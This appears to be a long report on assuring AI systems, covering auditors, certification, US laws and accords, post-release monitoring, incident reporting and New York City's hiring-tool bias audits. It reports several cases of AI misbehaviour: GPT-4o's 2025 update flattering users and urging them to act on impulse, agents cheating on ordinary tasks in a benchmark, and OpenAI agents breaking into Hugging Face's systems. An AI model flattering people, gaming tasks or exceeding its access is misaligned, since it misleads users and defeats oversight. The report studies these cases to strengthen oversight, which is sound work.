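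An independent assurer may still not know what to look for. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a job they don't understand. A developer might have specialists in training data, chips, security and biology, and few outside bodies can match that range. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor bring in subcontractors for particular fields and take responsibility for the result.

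An assurer needs auditing experience as well as technical skill. Someone who is very good at breaking models may never have checked whether a company follows its own release procedure, and an experienced auditor may be unable to tell a weak test from a strong one. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's new arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

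Buyers have little information for comparing assurers. Anthropic acknowledged in September that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. For third-party evaluations more generally, there is AEF-1, a standard on independence, access and transparency to which METR's staff contributed, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). An assurer that follows AEF-1 makes some checkable commitments about how the work was done, but the standard does not cover whether its staff are competent.

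In September 2025, no accredited organisation in Britain was issuing certificates of competence in AI assurance. The government's roadmap proposed a consortium to work on a code of ethics and a skills framework, as groundwork for a future profession. Until that profession exists, an individual assurer's certificate may represent a demanding examination or a weekend course. It is more informative to ask for the names of the people who did the work, two or three earlier reports on similar systems, and an example of a serious fault they found.

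Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for frontier auditors, with separate endorsements for specialities, and a body to audit the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. If this system is set up too early, inspectors could be enforcing a checklist while the technology moves on. They recognise this danger, but they also want the number of auditors to grow fast, which will be hard to do without lowering standards.

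### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Organisations can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews it uses to govern its AI. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. Certification of management systems is therefore better established than certification of individual assurers.

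The certificate covers the organisation, so it contains no measurement of a product. For the refund chatbot in the first section, the certifier would look for evidence that the supplier had assessed the chatbot's risks, put someone in charge of them, kept records and corrected problems. The supplier could do all of this and still sell a chatbot that gets 5% of refund questions wrong, provided it had identified that risk and decided to accept it. The certifier would not normally put 2,000 refund questions to the chatbot and count the errors.

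A certificate still has some value to the retailer as evidence that a complaint will reach somebody responsible and that the next version will go through a set procedure. Before relying on it, the retailer should read its scope, which may cover only one office or product line, and check that a recognised body has accredited the certifier. The supplier must also keep a "statement of applicability", usually more revealing than the certificate, that lists which of the standard's controls it uses and explains why it leaves out others.

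Some schemes try to combine both kinds of evidence. One new offering pairs an examination under SOC 2, the data-protection standard common among makers of AI agents, with technical tests that the certifier runs on the agents every quarter. The tests should catch some faults that a review of procedures would miss, though a buyer's own version of an agent may still behave differently from the one tested.

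### The White House accord

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

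The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place and "aim to" convene an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

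A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The companies will also hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, which is odd because an auditor needs criteria to judge a company against. Either the auditors will begin without criteria, or the companies will write the standards after choosing who will apply them.

The accord also does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Avani Desai points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026). Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and an auditor might even assess controls it had helped to design. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and the remedies she proposes, such as minimum qualifications and accreditation, would favour firms like hers. The article discloses this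 interest, and her criticism is still correct.

The gap matters in practice because Anthropic already works with METR, Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and may regard its promise as fulfilled. But METR has been wary of the word "audit". It explained in an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

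### State laws on outside audits

State laws differ on whether AI developers must undergo outside review. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe any use of third-party evaluators but does not require them to use one. Illinois requires an outside audit every year.

| Arrangement | Binding? | Outside check | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | An external auditor, with no definition of who qualifies | Hire by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing |
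| California, SB 53 | Yes | None required; the developer describes any it uses | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes | A third party audits compliance with the law | Every year |
| Anthropic's proposed federal rules | Not law | At least one evaluator with no financial ties to the developer | Hire within six months of the rules taking effect |

The Illinois law sets a regular deadline, which the accord lacks. But the developer still hires the auditor, and a compliance audit can pass a weak safety framework. Anthropic's proposal handles the choice of evaluator better, but Congress has not adopted it. In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which lists embedded evaluators among five principles for federal legislation. A legal duty would address Gyges's complaint that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes.

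### Who has to prove what

Even an assurer with good access, no conflicts and an excellent team can end up with the burden of proof. This happens when a developer releases an AI model unless evaluators find a danger in it. The maker of a new drug, by contrast, has to show that it is safe and effective before selling it. Evaluators also have less time, less information and fewer people than the developer. A conclusion such as "we found no evidence of danger in three weeks" then works as permission to release the model, although it may only reflect how short the search was.

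An evaluator's presence can also make a company look more closely supervised than it is, whether or not anyone intends it to. Gyges suspects that creating this impression is the real purpose of embedding METR at Anthropic, and that it will undermine proper regulation. There is no evidence of such an intention, and Amodei is now asking for a law.

The best argument for using outside checks before AI has a licensing system like the one for drugs is that they have found errors that would otherwise have stood. METR found a miscounted survey answer and questioned whether Anthropic's models had already crossed a warning threshold. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that Epic's original sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals had already adopted, missed two thirds of cases at their own hospital.

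This is a strong case for outside checks, but it doesn't settle what should happen when a check is inconclusive. The developer can keep the burden of proof if it has to write the safety case, with its claims and evidence, and an outsider looks for flaws in it. AAL-2 audits would work roughly this way, with auditors verifying most or all of the developer's case. Someone must also decide in advance that an unproven claim counts as a failure.

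In its review of the February risk report, METR thought the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but judged Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate. Under a rule like the one for drugs, Anthropic would have had to produce better evidence before releasing the model. Instead, the public had already been using it for months. A hospital or retailer can't set this stricter rule for everyone, but it can write it into its own contract, requiring the supplier to prove the claim to an assurer of the buyer's choice before the system goes live.

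## After release: monitoring, changes and acting on findings

When a supplier proves a claim about an AI system before launch, the proof covers only one version of the system in one setting. The claim can later become false even if the test was faultless.

Any of five changes could make the test results for the refund chatbot from the first section out of date. The developer of the underlying model might replace it with a newer one. The retailer might edit the chatbot's standing instructions, or connect it to the payment system, so that a wrong answer leads to a wrong payment. New users might arrive, such as business customers with long and complicated orders. Or the retailer might cut its returns period from 30 days to 14, in which case the chatbot would be wrong if it kept giving the same answers it gave in the test.

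The retailer may not hear about some of these changes. If the supplier offers a fixed, dated version of the model, it's worth choosing, because the retailer can then decide when to switch and can test the new version first.

### Audits take longer than releases

Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). That is roughly one every two weeks. The lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues propose typically takes a few weeks, and the next level up takes months. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two risk assessment exercises in 2026, one from February to March and one from August to October. At Google DeepMind's pace, a developer could release several models before an auditor finished auditing the first.

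Developers sometimes deal with this by rushing the evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes "razor-thin" turnaround times and warns that these cast doubt on the methods and findings.

It makes more sense to use automated tests for each release and concentrate slower audits on the developer's procedures, which change less often than its models. Automated tests can keep up with releases. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has safety results for 78 models, including two from mid-November 2026, and the company keeps its test questions private. In its test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, so a good result for one Gemini model is poor evidence about another.

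### Changes that should trigger a new check

Nobody has agreed when a deployed system needs testing again. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from NIST, list it among the open questions, along with when it is safe to stop. Until there is a standard, an assurer can ask which part of the claim each change could break. These are reasonable starting points:

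| Change | What may no longer hold | Smallest sensible check |
|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | Almost every result about behaviour | The full test with new questions, and the old version on the same questions for comparison |
| Edited instructions, filters or tone | Error and refusal rates | A sample of every type of question, including types the edit wasn't meant to affect |
| New tool or permission, or less human approval | Any claim about how much harm an error can do | Tests of the new action on dummy accounts, then live use with low limits |
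| New language, site or group of users | Results for those users | A separate sample from that group |
| New policy, law or reference data | The list of correct answers | A corrected list, then a test of the affected questions |
| Serious incident, or more complaints than an agreed limit | Possibly the whole claim | An investigation of the cause, before anyone decides what to test |
| No recorded change for a year | Anything that drifted unnoticed | A fresh sample of real use |

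A repeat test has to be large enough for a good system to pass. By the 3/n rule, 300 questions answered without an error support a claim of "at most 1%". But a chatbot that gets 0.5% of questions wrong, which is well within the claim, has only a 22% chance of answering all 300 correctly. With the original 2,000 questions and up to 12 errors allowed, it would pass about 79% of the time. A retailer that insists on a small test with no errors allowed will reject good updates, and its staff will soon ignore the results.

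### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer can run every test it has planned and still release a bad update. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the update turned out to be sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened in unusual detail.

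OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Assuming from separate good results that the changes would work well together is the same mistake as multiplying the chatbot's error rate by the staff's.

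Before launch, automated tests of the model's ability and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small share of users got the new version while others kept the old one, and those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none of the testers explicitly reported sycophancy.

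OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems. The company went ahead with the release because the figures were good, even though a few people were uneasy.

The user trial was probably weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI uses thumbs-up ratings among its measures in A/B tests, and it had just trained the model to earn them. A model that flatters people will do well on that measure, even though they may later regret what they did because it agreed with them. In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

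Monitoring after release worked much better. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the standing instructions that night to limit the damage and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised several changes:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or personality, can now block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
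- The release process will include tests for sycophancy.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The last promise matters most to anyone who relies on an earlier test. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it proactively, so a deployer had little reason to think its earlier test results no longer applied. The account is OpenAI's own and gives no figures for how sycophantic the model became or how many people it harmed. Even a fast rollback can't undo any decisions people made on the model's advice over the weekend.

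### What monitoring can and cannot see

Sycophancy was fairly easy to notice because so many people encountered it at once and complained, but many failures are harder to notice. To find out why, Rao and her colleagues held three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants from government, companies and universities, and reviewed 87 papers. Their report catalogues expert opinion, so it doesn't measure how common each difficulty is.

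Privacy limits what anyone can look at. Conversation logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and a developer may have promised business customers not to share their logs. Even with names removed, times and other details can still identify a person. Some companies publish only summaries of how people use their systems, which protects users better but hides the individual cases an investigator needs. Employers also can't see the work questions that staff ask a chatbot through personal accounts.

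The logs also stop when the conversation does. If a chatbot wrongly refuses a customer a refund, the customer may close the page, which looks in the log like a short, successful chat. If a chatbot's health advice leads someone to delay seeing a doctor, the harm appears in a hospital's records weeks later, and people may never connect it to the advice. Harm spread thinly over thousands of people may not be visible in any single case.

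Even with complete logs, people disagree about what to count. Workshop participants complained that there were no accepted standards to monitor against and that it was often unclear what to measure. Correct answers to compare with the system's output can be slow, expensive or impossible to get. Asking users doesn't solve this, since most people ignore pop-up surveys and unhappy users are more likely to reply.

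The information is also split between the developer and the deployer. The developer knows when the model changed and may see the same fault across hundreds of customers, but it doesn't know whether a refund was correct or a patient recovered. The deployer can find that out but can't inspect the model. A contract can require the developer to give notice of every change and the deployer to report confirmed errors with the date and model version.

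Monitoring detects problems faster when staff check more replies. Suppose a chatbot's error rate is 0.5% and staff mark 200 random replies a week, so they expect one error. If they raise the alarm at five errors in a week, chance alone will set it off about once in five years. If an update then increases the error rate to 2%, staff expect four errors a week. The chance of an alarm in any one week is only about 37%, and the average wait is nearly three weeks. At 100,000 questions a month, more than 1,200 customers would get a wrong answer in that time. If staff marked 1,000 replies a week and set the alarm at 12 errors, they would have a 98% chance of catching the change in the first week.

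A deployer should check far more replies just after a change than in a month without one. Someone also has to know what to do when monitoring finds a problem. One workshop participant said it was unclear what the plan was once somebody had detected an anomaly.

### Monitoring in American hospitals

Hospitals are better placed than most deployers because they often learn what happened to the patient. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey of how hospitals use AI that predicts things such as a patient's risk of readmission. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used such models within their electronic records. The users reported these checks:

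| Check | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Monitoring after introduction | 58% | 20% | 18% |

The 79% of these hospitals that monitored their models therefore include a fifth that monitored only some or a few. The survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's health technology, usually the chief information officer, and nearly one in five of these respondents didn't know whether anyone monitored the models.

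The figures probably make hospitals as a whole look better than they are. Only 51% of invited hospitals took part. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this, but a hospital with a good monitoring programme may still be more willing to describe it. The answers are also self-reported. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, respondents indicated what proportion of their models had gone through each type of check with local data. A monthly review of missed diagnoses and a yearly look at the number of alerts could both count as monitoring.

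Three quarters of the hospitals said more than one group was accountable for evaluating AI, and a quarter named four. Sharing accountability brings in more kinds of expertise, but each group may assume another is doing the monitoring. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to evaluate accuracy and bias locally. They also have the fewest patients to learn from, so they would gain most from pooling their results.

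The share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71% in a year, and the share that checked them for bias rose from 44% to 57%. The 2023 survey had no question about monitoring, so it is unclear whether monitoring also improved.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

The maker of a faulty medical device may have to recall it, either by removing it or by correcting it where it is. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) against the agency's recall records in November 2024. They found that 60 of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recall events in total. Most of these events were for diagnostic or measurement errors.

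Of the 182 recalls, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for all devices cleared through the same route, 510(k), which does not require a prospective test on people. Some devices had many recalls, so counting devices is safer than counting recalls. The team estimated that 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year and 8.2% within five, so about two fifths of the devices recalled within five years were first recalled in the first year. Repairs were often slow. At the end of the study, 108 of the recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

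One study found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, but a later study makes the link look less certain. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 devices and found recalls for 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After they adjusted for other differences between devices, such as whether the software came with hardware, the estimates were too imprecise to show how much the missing evidence mattered.

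Ren and colleagues also found that the most common problems among recalled devices concerned how the devices were used, including people not using the software as its maker expected. Testing accuracy on stored records can't reveal such problems. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, they found no matching problem report in either the FDA's database or the safety notices of 18 European countries. A hospital that monitored only those sources would have had no warning of problems with about half of the devices.

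Recalls alone are also a poor measure of safety. A device may have no recalls because it works well or because nobody has checked it, and Lee and colleagues could not count faults that makers fixed in ordinary software updates. They suggest that clearances could lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data by a deadline. A buyer can do something similar by approving a system for six months and renewing only if the results at the buyer's own site are good enough. But the buyer would need to enforce the deadline, because an outdated system can stay in use for years, as Epic's old sepsis model did.

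### Incident reports to regulators

Developers of the most capable models have a legal duty to report some failures. In California the duty comes from SB 53, the transparency law. In the EU it comes from the AI Act, and a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show compliance adds deadlines. The main terms, as first adopted in 2025 for SB 53 and the code, are these:

| | California | European Union |
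|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above $10^{25}$ operations |
| What counts | Death or injury from a loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage); a model deceiving its developer, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment |
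| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" under the Act; from 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Who gets the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The AI Act has separate reporting rules for makers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools. The EU has been revising the start dates of its rules for these systems, so a deployer should check whether the rules already apply to its product.

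The thresholds for reporting an incident are high, especially in California. An agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone would probably have to be reported there only if it had also deceived its developer. The EU code covers serious cybersecurity breaches and allows five days to report them. Neither would require a report of five hundred wrong refund answers a month. The GPT-4o update would have to be reported only if someone could show that it had seriously harmed a person.

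Some practical questions about incident reporting are still open. According to Ziosi and colleagues, one choice California has to make early is how to sort incident reports by urgency. New York and Illinois have since adopted laws similar to California's. Participants in the NIST workshops didn't know where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to ordinary security flaws. They also saw little incentive to report at all, and thought that current tracking depended too much on which incidents reach the news.

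A report is more useful if someone outside the company can check it. After OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems, outside evaluators investigated the agents' behaviour, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Neither duty in the table guarantees such an investigation, and a deployer may never see the reports that developers file. The deployer should therefore set its own, lower threshold in the contract, such as any confirmed error that cost a customer money, and ask the supplier to report similar faults found by other customers.

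### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

Finding a fault helps only if someone fixes it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center paper by Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler, looks for public signs that AI companies had acted on the work of outside evaluators.

Researchers collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. Many of these were not about a danger in a particular system, so the researchers narrowed them to 211 adverse findings. Each was based on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that could be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. The researchers had set criteria for significant risk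 beforehand, and 179 of the 211 findings met them.

For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), the team found no specific and proportionate response from the company. To count, a response had to be a concrete step, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the step publicly and say which finding prompted it.

Governments did little more. The team found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings in some documented way, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

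The study counts only public evidence, so it misses private fixes and doesn't show that companies ignored 86% of serious findings. Companies may keep fixes quiet because describing a new safeguard can help an attacker, and crediting a critic draws attention to the fault. A company might also have solved the problem in its next model without mentioning the report. Casper helped write the proposal for frontier audits by Brundage and colleagues, so he already favoured stronger outside checks.

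Private fixes would have to be very common to make the result reassuring. If companies had privately fixed half of the 154 findings, 77 would remain, still 43% of all the significant findings. The test was also lenient in that a company could pass by documenting a fix that didn't work. For a buyer, a private fix has much the same effect as no fix, because a hospital or retailer reading the evaluation can't tell whether the fault is still there and must either test for it again or assume it is.

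The Belfer Center team compares evaluators of AI with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and concludes that AI needs formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. Existing American rules in three of those fields give an idea of what such duties look like:

- In transportation, the National Transportation Safety Board can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations. But when it sends one to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal.
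- FDA inspectors leave a drug maker with a written list of the problems they saw. If the company replies within 15 business days, the agency will generally consider the reply before deciding whether to send a public warning letter.
- In finance, the board that inspects audit firms keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for 12 months. It publishes them if the firm has not dealt with them to the board's satisfaction by then.

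The finance rule seems the most useful model for AI. It gives a company time to repair a dangerous fault before attackers can read about it, and a reason not to stay silent. A year is far too long for a model that may be obsolete in two months, but 30 or 60 days could work. Someone would still have to decide whether the repair was good enough, and for most AI systems no public body has that job.

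A buyer can write a small version of this into its contract. The supplier would have to respond to each finding in writing by a fixed date, by repairing the fault, disputing it with evidence, or accepting the risk and explaining why. The person who found the fault, or another outsider, would then test the repair with new examples. The buyer also needs the right to switch the system off in the meantime, and enough trained staff to do the work without it. OpenAI could go back to its previous model in about a day, but a retailer that has dismissed its refund team would have no staff to process refunds if it switched its system off.

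## A worked case: New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias every year and to publish the results. The City Council passed it in November 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It was the first law to require bias audits of commercial software. Because the audits are public, outsiders have been able to check each step, from which tools employers submit to how the city responds to faults.

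### What the law requires

The duties in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) fall on employers and employment agencies, not on the companies that make the tools. Before an employer uses a covered tool to screen applicants or staff seeking promotion, it must

- get an independent auditor to carry out a bias audit, and repeat this every year
- publish a summary of the results on its website, with the date it began using the tool
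- give candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days' notice of the tool and of the qualifications and characteristics it will assess

The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. The fine is up to $500 for the first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of noncompliant use counts as a separate violation.

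The auditor must compare how the tool treats people by sex, race and combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. The law sets no pass mark. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ for employers, confirms that an employer need not act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. In one of the city's example audits, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives an above-median score to 75% of Hispanic men and 25% of Asian women. An employer that published those figures would meet the law's disclosure requirement.

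### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rule, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score 60% of the weight and an interview 40% therefore needs an audit. Another employer using the same tool can argue that it doesn't need one because it weights the two equally, and nobody outside the company can see the weights. The law also leaves out tools that search for people to invite to apply, because those people aren't applicants yet.

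Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to find out how many employers were complying about five months after enforcement began. They had 155 students act as job seekers and look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

These figures are weak evidence of how many employers broke the law. If researchers found no audit on an employer's website, the employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool isn't covered, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have hidden the report somewhere obscure on the site, or never have heard of the law. Eighteen audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but 6% if 300 did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that researchers can count the employers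 that comply but can't tell which of the others are in breach.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year (365 days at $1,500) and point out that a discrimination case can cost much more. A published audit with bad results could help someone bring such a case. Published audits may therefore come disproportionately from employers whose results look good.

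If employers filed a scope statement with the city for every hiring tool, including those they consider exempt, officials could check the exemptions.

### Where the data come from

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the audits. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against discrimination. The city keeps no public register, so the team searched employers' and auditors' websites for 18 months. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit. Some employers had posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, so the earlier results disappeared.

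An audit normally has to use historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real candidates. Three quarters of the reports did so, 16% used test data, and the researchers couldn't tell what the remaining 9% had used.

Historical data can come from other employers. An employer that already uses the tool must contribute its own records to the pool, but they can be a tiny part of it, and the other employers may have been hiring for quite different jobs. An invented example shows how pooling can hide a problem:

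| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.40 |
| Pooled | 500 of 1,000 | 470 of 1,000 | 0.94 |

Employer B could publish the 0.94 on its website, even though its own use of the tool selects men two and a half times as often as women. Readers of the real audits usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted them. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports from different companies and thought it likely that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had published some of the same analyses of HireVue's tools. The rules allow this, but the reports didn't make clear whether the companies had done so.

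Test data are any data that don't come from real use of the tool. An employer may rely on them when there are too few historical records for a "statistically significant" audit. The department has not defined that phrase and has set no standards for test data, except that the summary must explain where they came from. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random-number function in Python. Random scores favour no group on average, so the audit was bound to look fairly good and contained no information about the tool. Another set of test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

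### How the impact ratio works

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the rates are 50% and 40%, so the men's ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.8. American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The women's ratio in this example is exactly at the threshold. The rule isn't the legal test for discrimination, and Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to meet it.

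Many tools give scores instead of selecting people. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. But an employer with 2,000 applicants might interview only the top 200. Suppose half of the 1,000 men and half of the 1,000 women score above the median, but the top 200 consists of 140 men and 60 women. The published ratio would be 1, while the ratio for interviews would be 0.43.

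Wright and colleagues' students found 13 different audit reports containing 386 ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Both results can be right because an audit contains many ratios, and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

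A low ratio can also be due to chance when groups are small. The city's "culture fit" example divides 168 applicants into 14 groups by race and sex, an average of 12 people each. The ratio for Asian women is only 0.33, which reflects three of 12 scoring above the median. If a fair tool gave each applicant a 50% chance of a high score, the lowest ratio among 14 groups of 12 would typically also be about 0.33. The auditor can leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some of the noise, but it often leaves Native American and Pacific Islander applicants with no published ratio.

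Auditors calculated the ratio differently. By the city's definition it can't exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because the auditor had used a group other than the most selected one as the baseline.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and audits leave these applicants out of the ratios. In Gerchick and colleagues' study, 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants, and several lacked it for far more applicants than they had it for. The auditor must report how many applicants were left out, but doesn't have to report how much including them could change the ratios.

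The difference can be large. Take the tool that selected 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and add 50 applicants of unknown sex. Gerchick and colleagues' method assumes that all the missing people belong to one group and works out the lowest and highest selection rates that group could have. With $s$ people selected out of $a$ known applicants, and $x$ applicants missing, the limits are

$$\frac{s}{a+x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{s+x}{a+x}$$

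If all 50 missing applicants were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 40/150, or 26.7%. If it selected them all, the rate would be 90/150, or 60%. Dividing these rates by the men's rate of 50% gives the first two ratios in this table. The other two assume that half of the missing applicants are women, as with the known applicants.

| Assumption about the 50 | Women selected | Women's rate | Impact ratio |
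|---|---|---|---|
| All women, none selected | 40 of 150 | 26.7% | 0.53 |
| All women, all selected | 90 of 150 | 60.0% | 1.20 |
| Half women, none of them selected | 40 of 125 | 32.0% | 0.64 |
| Half women, all of them selected | 65 of 125 | 52.0% | 1.04 |

The actual ratio behind the reported 0.8 could therefore be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. At 1.2, women would be the most selected group, so by the city's definition their ratio would become 1 and the men's 0.83. This range simplifies by keeping the men's rate at 50%, although in the milder case the other 25 people are men and would change that rate.

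When Gerchick and colleagues applied the extreme assumption to the real audits that gave the number of missing applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Both figures count ratios that the missing applicants could have pushed below 0.8 in the worst case under each assumption, not tools shown to be biased. The researchers think it unlikely that all the missing applicants belong to one group, but they found little reason to believe that people who withhold their race or sex are just like those who state it. The 28% is therefore more plausible than the 70%, but it is not a safe upper limit.

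The city forbids auditors from filling the gaps by guessing race or sex from names or other details. Auditors could still publish a range like the one above and report how often the tool selected applicants of unknown race or sex, which is information the employer already has. If the tool selected 45% of applicants whose race and sex were known and 10% of the others, the auditor would have a good reason to find out who the others were.

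Some auditors and sellers drew confident conclusions anyway. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when demographic data was missing for the great majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. A dashboard for another tool marked every result green using only test data. Local Law 144 bars auditors who have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's maker, but it doesn't limit what auditors or their clients can claim about the results.

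### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a report on how the department enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's auditors called the system ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

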